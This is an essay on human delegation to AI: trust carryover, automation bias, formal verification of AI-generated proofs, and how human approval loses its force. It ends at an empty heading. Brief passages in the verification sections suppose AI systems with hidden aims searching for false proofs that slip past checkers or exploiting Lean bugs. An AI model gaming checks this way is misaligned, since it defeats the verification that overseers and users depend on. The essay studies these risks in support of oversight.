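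Trust may spread more widely when people use one assistant for several jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for finding grammar errors, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively and varied the order of the tasks. People who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. The more accurate they thought it was, the more likely they were to let it answer for them.

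Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would judge an AI afresh on each new task. This seems too strict, because a company that builds a good picture reader may well build a good trip planner. The carryover is also modest. If 30% to 40% of an impression carries over with each change of task, a 10-point impression shrinks to 1 or 2 points after two changes. But people were slow to correct their impressions, adjusting them only about half as much after each answer as Bayes' rule prescribes.

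People also seem to turn to algorithms mainly when a task is hard. In three online experiments from 2021, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then could revise their estimate after seeing advice. The advice was the same whether its label credited an algorithm or the average guess of 5,000 people. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice, especially for crowded photographs that were hard to count. In one experiment, they showed no clear preference for the algorithm on easy photographs, so their extra trust in it on hard tasks did not fully spread to easy ones.

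### Assuming that AI shares one's aims

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the best decision about a bus stop depends on what the city values. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make choices, such as how much money to bet or give to a stranger, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. For example, those who gave away more money tended to expect it to give more too.

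This makes the council's delegation problem worse. In the delegation model, the council should make the market shuttle decision itself if the system's aim differs from its own by 3. But if the council perceives only half of that difference, it expects a loss of 2.25 from delegating, compared with 4 from deciding for itself. It therefore delegates and suffers a loss of 9.

He and colleagues show that in such cases better alignment can do harm. If the system's aim differed from the council's by 5, the council would perceive a difference of 2.5 and keep the decision, at a loss of 4. Reducing the actual difference to 3 leads the council to delegate and more than doubles its loss. The harm disappears once the difference falls below 2.

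Participants who used AI more did not predict its choices any better. Participants projected their preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto AI, so the council might make the same mistake with a new transport chief. But they predicted other people's choices much more accurately than AI's.

### Using AI because one has just used it

The best evidence on easy tasks comes from three experiments with 2,691 people, reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used an easy and a harder version of each of 12 tasks. In the easy versions, for example, people had to add 27 and 56 or name one Olympic medallist. In the harder versions, they had to add seven numbers or name five medallists. People could do any of the tasks alone in under five minutes.

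In the first experiment, 498 people each did four tasks on a page with a GPT-4o chatbot that they could use or ignore. A separate group only said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. In the second experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, while others did the tasks either with AI or without it.

| | What people predicted | What happened |
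|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks done with AI | 20% | 38% |
| Harder tasks done with AI | 46% | 57% |
| Average time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Average time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Average time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People used AI less for easy tasks than for harder ones, but the gap between prediction and behaviour was larger for the easy ones. Yu and colleagues call it an efficiency-gain illusion when people expect AI to save more time or effort than it does. Participants estimated fairly accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. On the easy tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower. They spent most of their time with AI writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of prompts straight from the instructions.

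This complicates the economic account of why people delegate easy tasks, which assumes that delegating them saves something. People may delegate because they believe it does, and that belief was mistaken, though not entirely. In the second experiment, which randomly assigned who used AI, using it reduced mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 people had expected. Some people may be willing to take 10 extra seconds if it means less thinking.

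The 38% probably overstates how much people relied on AI, because Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot a single message, including those who were curious or only wanted to check their own answer. The 20% is the share of a different group who said they would prefer to use AI, which isn't quite a forecast of what they would do. These two problems are still unlikely to explain the whole gap. On five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% of that group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the first group did.

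The third experiment tested whether using AI makes people more likely to use it again. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference seems to come from having used AI earlier.

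The ability model predicts that seeing AI succeed at hard tasks should make people trust it with easy ones, and that seeing it succeed at easy tasks should have less effect. But the carryover appeared whether people had started with easy tasks or harder ones, and using AI twice for something trivial was enough. This looks more like habit than a judgment based on how hard the tasks were. It suggests that people don't need to see AI do anything impressive before they start giving it easy decisions. Its success on hard problems may matter mostly because it gets people to start using it.

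Using AI also made people slightly less likely to agree that they could do the easy tasks faster alone, even though those who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer.

The experiment can't entirely rule out inference. The harder tasks were still simple, and people learn little about an AI from seeing it add seven numbers. Some participants may also have taken the instruction to use AI at the start as a sign that the researchers didn't mind. The largest uncertainty is how long the effect lasts. Yu and colleagues measured it within a single session, but Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. In that time, users could form a habit, but they could also notice that doing simple sums like 27 plus 56 in their heads is faster than typing a prompt.

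### Whether easy mistakes put people off

In a study of 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that errors on easy tasks may damage trust in an AI less than expected (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). If people reasoned as the ability model suggests, such errors would quickly reduce trust and limit the spread of delegation.

Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes to seven. The researchers made it fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But those who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid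 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An effect of a few cents, about as large as that of two extra errors, is still possible. In a survey, participants' opinion of how much AI would help them did fall more after easy errors. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI may also have reacted more strongly to them, but Anthis and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis.

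These results may differ from those of Dreyfuss and Raux because people saw more examples. In the mathematics experiment on changing expectations, people saw a single answer and had to guess the rest. Here they saw ten diagrams in order of complexity, then a summary, so they could work out where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept an unusual pattern of ability if it is clear enough. For example, people trust calculators even though calculators can't hold a conversation.

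If this is right, a clear record of what AI gets wrong could help the council keep using the system for rosters after a silly mistake about a bus stop, and keep handling bus stops itself even though the rosters are excellent. Learning what a general assistant gets wrong is much harder, because its users keep giving it new kinds of tasks.

### What people do with more experience

Outside the laboratory, people give AI more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

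Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who supervise this way are delegating but not necessarily deferring to the agent, provided they watch closely enough to notice a mistake.

Some of this trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Heavy users may also have been more trusting from the start, since people who dislike the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. These figures mostly concern software, so they don't show whether a programmer who trusts the agent with code also trusts it to book a holiday.

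People sometimes supervise hard tasks less closely than easy ones. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, so approving each one is impractical. People may therefore give AI more freedom on a hard task even if they don't trust it more.

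Later figures from Anthropic suggest that people pay more attention to an AI's plans than to its individual actions. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out actions but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they seem to have kept some control over the choice of plan. Most of the actions were probably harmless, but people also became less careful over time. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests.

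A supplier can spread delegation to millions of small decisions by changing one default. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Under this setting, a program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can change the setting, but those who don't are delegating the approval of each step without having decided to trust the agent more.

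### Personal agents

Personal agents handle both hard and easy tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested that people ask the same assistant to analyse three competitors and to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, connects to email and calendars, decides when to use them and can run repetitive tasks on a schedule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are more recent personal agents that can shop and send email for users.

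The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that when someone uses one agent for everything, a good analysis of competitors may make them more willing to let it do their shopping. Agents could also remove the need to write prompts, which was the main thing that made AI slow in Yu and colleagues' experiments. People spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds dealing with the answers, while someone working alone took 93.7 seconds. If an agent needed no prompt, only the 37.6 seconds would remain, and the belief that AI saves a lot of time on small tasks would be largely correct.

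The participants in those experiments also had to decide each time whether to use the chatbot. Someone who sets up an agent to order groceries every Friday decides only once. After that, the agent keeps doing the shopping unless the person makes the effort to take it back.

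## Which AI solutions people can check

People who hand a task to AI can still catch its mistakes if they can check the result. How easily they can check it depends more on the kind of task than on its difficulty.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Someone factoring 1,022,117 with pencil and paper could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would fail 168 times before finding that 1,009 works. Anyone given the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can confirm it with a single multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody could recover them from the product within a lifetime using the published methods for ordinary computers.

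A person who checks a factorization by multiplying the factors doesn't need to trust whoever supplied them. The product is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI system with hidden aims.

The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers expect that it can't. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, though P versus NP itself was still open.

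### Three kinds of check

For many problems, checking takes much longer than a multiplication, and for some it never ends.

| Check | Examples | What settles the matter | When people find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and mechanical | A proof written as code, a program run against tests, a bus roster | A computer applies fixed rules | Within minutes or days |
| Slow but real | A newly designed protein, an election forecast | A laboratory experiment, or the event itself | After weeks, months or years |
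| Weak or absent | A transport policy for 2060, a military strategy, a theory in philosophy | People weigh the arguments and often still disagree | Perhaps never |

Problems can move from one row to another. Mathematicians used to rely almost entirely on expert readers to check proofs, but these readers are slow and sometimes miss errors. A computer could check a proof only after people had translated it into code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that this took about 20 work-years for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

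A single project can also need all three kinds of check. The council can check a roster immediately and count passengers after a year, but it may never settle whether the network is fair.

AI tends to be best at problems whose solutions can be checked mechanically, partly because developers can have a system make a huge number of attempts and reward the ones that pass. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind recent mathematical results to work for anything people can definitely test. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI's skill won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

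### Why a harder problem can be safer to delegate

Whether people can check an AI system's answers can matter more than how often the system is right. Suppose a system succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts to prove very hard theorems, and a perfect checker rejects the other 90. People end up with 10 correct proofs and no false ones. Now suppose the same system makes the right decision about 90 of 100 bus stops, but nobody can tell which 90. The council adopts all 100 decisions, including the 10 bad ones, even though the system is nine times as reliable on bus stops as on theorems.

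People can rely on checked proofs only if the checker is very good. If an AI system produces 10 correct proofs in 100 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of false proofs, people will accept about one false proof along with the 10 correct ones. If the theorems are so hard that the system succeeds only once in 100 attempts, about half of the accepted proofs will be false. Harder problems therefore need stricter checks. A system that makes many attempts may also find kinds of false proof that the checker fails to catch, either by chance or by searching for them.

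A good check also makes the system's aims matter less. In the delegation model, a small chance of a badly misaligned system was enough reason for the council to keep the market shuttle. Even a badly misaligned system can't make a false proof pass a sound checker. But when many answers would pass, the system's aims can still affect which one it picks. Thousands of rosters may satisfy every rule, and some of them will give the same drivers every Sunday shift.

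Correct answers can also be dangerous, since a working design for a poison would pass every laboratory test. Checking an answer removes only the risk of unknowingly acting on a wrong one.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics in 2026 shows how much people can delegate to AI when they have a strong check on its work. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. The number of primes up to n is close to what you would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error no larger than roughly the square root of n. Below one million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

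On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was made with the company's model Claude and consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. The announcement said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later called that a joke, and the real figure is about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

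A mathematician who read a page every ten minutes, 40 hours a week, would need almost five years to get through 60,000 pages. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independently written checking program checked the whole Lean proof in less than 28 minutes. The day after the release, Lean users, including the volunteers who maintain its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

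*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they checked the proof. They confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

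Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so one of Anthropic's AI products helped to check another's work. But the checks don't rely on Claude alone, because the checking programs are separate from it and other people repeated the work themselves.

People had also set the exact question before AI answered it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. Alpöge's code had to prove that statement, so Claude could not substitute an easier one.

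On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), about eight hours later several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Although people could read Masullo's proof, it was less reliable than Alpöge's.

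### Checking that the right thing was proved

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean that appear to state it also allow the numbers to be zero, which makes the formal statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

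Experts can usually spot such a slip in two lines of definitions. But an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

The Lean code released with a paper doesn't always match the paper. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume so. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof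 does not correspond to the written proof, so readers can't rely on Lean's check of the code to confirm that the written proof is correct.

Non-experts find it hard to tell whether a body of code proves what its authors say it does, so in *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean-verified results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into code but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

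Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, and wants them fixed urgently. But by the time the Riemann proof appeared, several AI results without a Lean certificate had been withdrawn, and none with one had been.

### When people also understand the proof

AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in 2026, and in this case people soon understood the argument. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran its research system with a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, according to its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The proof checker Lean accepted the proof. Four researchers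 who had settled a special case in August then read it and wrote an exposition for other experts.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Scientists rely on one another like this all the time, and in this case someone could explain the argument to the others.

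On the day the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them. A readable proof about idealised fluids ranked first, and a proof about more realistic fluids, with a clear strategy but a rough text, ranked second. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the Riemann proof's ideas for themselves.

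In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. People used to have to understand some of the ideas behind an enormously complicated logical proof before they could produce it, but AI can now supply a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede hold that certifying an answer is not enough to solve a problem.

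AI can also help people read proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in *Shtetl-Optimized*, Moshkovitz called the paper impossible to read without AI help and described asking OpenAI's Astra model to piece together claims scattered through the text. A mathematician who does this can still check the explanation against the paper, but has delegated some of the work of understanding the proof as well as producing it.

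### Whether enough is left for people

Mathematicians still choose most of the questions, state the definitions, work out what the proofs mean and teach the next generation. Their contribution to the proofs varies. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, and the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. But most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

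Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. By that standard, a certified proof is a great gain even before anyone understands it. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) describes a stronger view, held by some mathematicians, that truth matters most and so society should give its resources to whatever is best at finding it, human or not. Aougab rejects this view, holding that mathematics is by definition a human practice and can't achieve its goals unless people have ample opportunity to study it.

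In a post written before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) pointed out that a solution would do little for weather forecasting, which already has good numerical methods. The problem mattered more as a source of further advances, and Tao warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. If so, people who still choose the questions might gradually get worse at choosing them, since much of their sense of which questions are worth asking comes from trying to answer them.

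Others see more room for people. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant fields and sustain communities of scholars, so AI can't finish mathematics by solving its open problems. Moshkovitz imagines a possible future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out.

Many younger mathematicians are less hopeful. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than half of those who used AI in their research said they didn't like using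 it. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription.

The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured intentions, and some people who expect to leave will stay. But if many do leave, fewer people will be able to judge whether a formal statement is the right one or explain a proof to others.

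STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to explain their work. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, so this requirement tests understanding much less reliably than the proof checker Lean tests a proof.

Under these arrangements, mathematicians still mostly choose the goals and can confirm that AI has met them. They delegated the Riemann proof to AI but did not defer to it on whether the proof was correct. They would be deferring if they also let AI decide which results mattered.

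### Software with proofs

Programmers usually check software by running it on examples, which can miss errors in cases nobody tried, while a single proof can cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In 2026, Claude produced machine-checked security proofs for 123 software libraries.

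People still have to decide whether a proof covers the right properties. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program gives the right answer. Slides from Lean (2026) include a theorem that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, but a compressor that never made any file smaller could satisfy that theorem.

The council would face the same problem if it asked for proof that its planning software was fair. Someone would first have to define fairness precisely enough for a computer to check, and that definition might matter more than the proof. If the council left the definition to the software supplier, the supplier would be setting part of the goal, even though the council could still check the result very well.

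### Forecasts

People can check a forecast only once the outcome is known. AI systems and professional forecasters were nearly tied in 2026 on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts.

One event is rarely enough to judge a forecaster, because an event with an 80% chance still fails to happen a fifth of the time. Suppose events that one forecaster rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, while events that another rates at 80% happen only 70% of the time. It would take about 64 such forecasts for the difference between them to be twice the typical error due to chance.

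People also get the score only after they have acted. The council can't know whether this year's forecast is right, but it can check the system's record on hundreds of earlier ones. A strong record is a good reason to trust the system on similar questions but a much weaker reason to trust it about 2060, because the record can only include questions that events have already settled.

Forecasts about policy are even harder to check. If a system predicts that a tram line would cut car traffic by 10% and the council builds the line, people can count the cars, but they can't observe the same city without the tram. If the council rejects the line, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Comparing cities that build similar lines at different times can provide some evidence. Research on how to make future AI systems safe has a similar problem, because people may need to choose a method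 before they can see how those systems behave.

The council can still make a vague decision easier to check. It could ask the system to predict passenger numbers, costs and walking times for the first two years, and agree in advance to reconsider the line if the predictions turn out to be wrong. But the council might then favor goals that are easy to measure, such as shorter journeys, over others that matter just as much to residents. These checks also only help if somebody carries them out, which is hard to guarantee when an official has hundreds of AI recommendations to sign.

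## When people approve but no longer decide

An official with hundreds of AI recommendations to sign can legally refuse any of them, but the effect of that right depends largely on how much the official knows about each one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, developed this idea into an economic theory of how formal authority can be separated from real authority.

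### The theory of formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has the right to choose one of several projects, and a subordinate investigates them and proposes one. Each either learns everything about the projects or learns nothing. An informed superior picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposed. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal, because a blind choice might be much worse and the two sides' aims overlap at least a little. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

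Suppose the council is the superior and the planning system is the subordinate. If the council has the answer with probability E and the system has it with probability e, the system has real authority when it has the answer and the council doesn't, which happens in (1 − E)e of cases.

| | E | e | The council decides | The system decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive council, weak system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
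| Overloaded council, strong system | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

The council has the same right to decide in both rows. It could move from one to the other without voting to delegate anything.

A sensible council might do so, because it chooses how much to investigate. In the model, the benefit of being informed is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of the council's favourite project and α is the share of that value the council gets, on average, from the system's favourite. If α and e are both 0.5, the benefit is 0.75B. If the system improves until α is 0.9 and e is 0.95, the benefit falls to 0.145B, about a fifth as much. The more capable and better aligned the system is, the less reason the council has to spend staff time checking it.

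Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in having an overloaded superior. Subordinates put less effort into finding good projects if they expect to be overruled, and an overloaded superior overrules them less often. But an AI system presumably works just as hard when someone will check its answer, so a council that overloads its officials loses control and gets little in return.

Even an uninformed superior may have some power. In one variant of the model, the superior refuses to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the worst project. This works only if the superior can verify the evidence.

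### How approval empties out

The theory treats the superior's information as separate from the subordinate's. In practice, an AI system may supply much of what the superior knows, including the list of options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, points out that whoever controls which alternatives people see can shape a decision without the right to approve it.

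Suppose the system draws up 1,000 bus networks, ranks them by journey time and shows the council the top three. If the council cares most about something unrelated to journey time, such as serving the poorest districts, the best of the three by that standard will on average beat only about 75% of the 1,000. Debating the three plans can't bring back the 997 that the system has already eliminated.

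An organisation can also make the system's output the default. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces in which an AI recommends who should do what. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations take effect unless employees justify overriding them. If a justification takes an hour to write, employees will probably let through a mistake that wastes only half an hour, even if there are a thousand such mistakes. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in health care, finance and management, found that in the management cases workers organised their actions around the AI's output, which became the default. One participant described it as "like a new manager".

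The system may also write the summary that the official reads before signing. A summary of a proposal to close a transit stop might report that 11 people use the stop each day but leave out that most of them are going to dialysis. The official would feel informed but might not know what to ask.

AI can produce recommendations faster than people can review them. An official who has to sign 300 in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when a decision is urgent, and doesn't check at all if the subordinate's aims are close enough to the superior's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors.

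*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. An official with 96 seconds and a one-paragraph summary would not meet these conditions.

### Officials who follow the score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Two Spanish risk tools often serve as examples, although both are much older than today's AI systems.

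VioGén, introduced in 2007, helps Spanish police protect women from domestic violence. Officers ask a woman a set of questions, and the software uses her answers to calculate a risk score that helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can overrule the score, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), an earlier Times report also reprinted by The Star, describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated at negligible or low risk.

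The score still seems to help predict who will be killed. About 85% of the women in active cases in late 2024 had a score indicating little risk, but only 56% of the women whose deaths were reviewed had such a score. This suggests women with higher scores were about four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

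*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas based on reverse engineering, concluded from the 95% figure that the police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but the figure alone doesn't prove it. Suppose one officer checks every case and the scores are right 95% of the time, while another checks one case in ten and the scores are right only half the time. If both overrule every error they find, both accept 95% of scores. To tell them apart, we need to know how accurate the scores are or how carefully the officers check them. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that Spain's interior ministry has rarely given academics access to VioGén's data.

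Catalan prisons use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. About 100 staff members called validators review its results. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's result "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). A 2014 report found that RisCanvi flagged 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend and gave a low rating to 57% of those who didn't. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the inmates it flagged did not reoffend.

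These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, RisCanvi would give a low rating to about 25 who reoffended and flag about 383 who didn't, so 408 ratings would not match what happened. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings would change 50, so even if every change were an improvement, 358 mismatches would remain.

This doesn't show that the validators were careless. A risk rating is only a probability, and perhaps nobody could have told which of the flagged inmates would stay out of trouble. Castillo Ocaranza found that RisCanvi is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If staff overrode it more often, they might keep more people in prison without predicting any better. Officials also supply the answers that both tools use to calculate scores, so the acceptance rate understates their part in the outcome.

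### Adopting wrong answers

Experiments can show what people do when a machine's answer is wrong and they could work out the right one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

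The first experiment had 359 participants. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

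The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced accuracy by 14 points overall, or by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it, assuming it had no effect on the others.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Officials who defer to an AI system may therefore sincerely believe they have reviewed its work.

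In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. This suggests that automation bias can be reduced, although even these participants accepted most of the wrong answers. Many officials get much weaker feedback. A parole board, for example, may wait years to learn how a case turned out, and it never learns what an inmate it kept in prison would have done if released.

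Shaw and Nave also gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad. But with the limit, people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. Rushed reviewers may therefore notice an error and still be unable to fix it.

All of this evidence comes from low-stakes puzzles designed to mislead people. Professionals working in their own field might do better, though they would also face errors harder to spot than a trick question.

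### A thousand targets in a day

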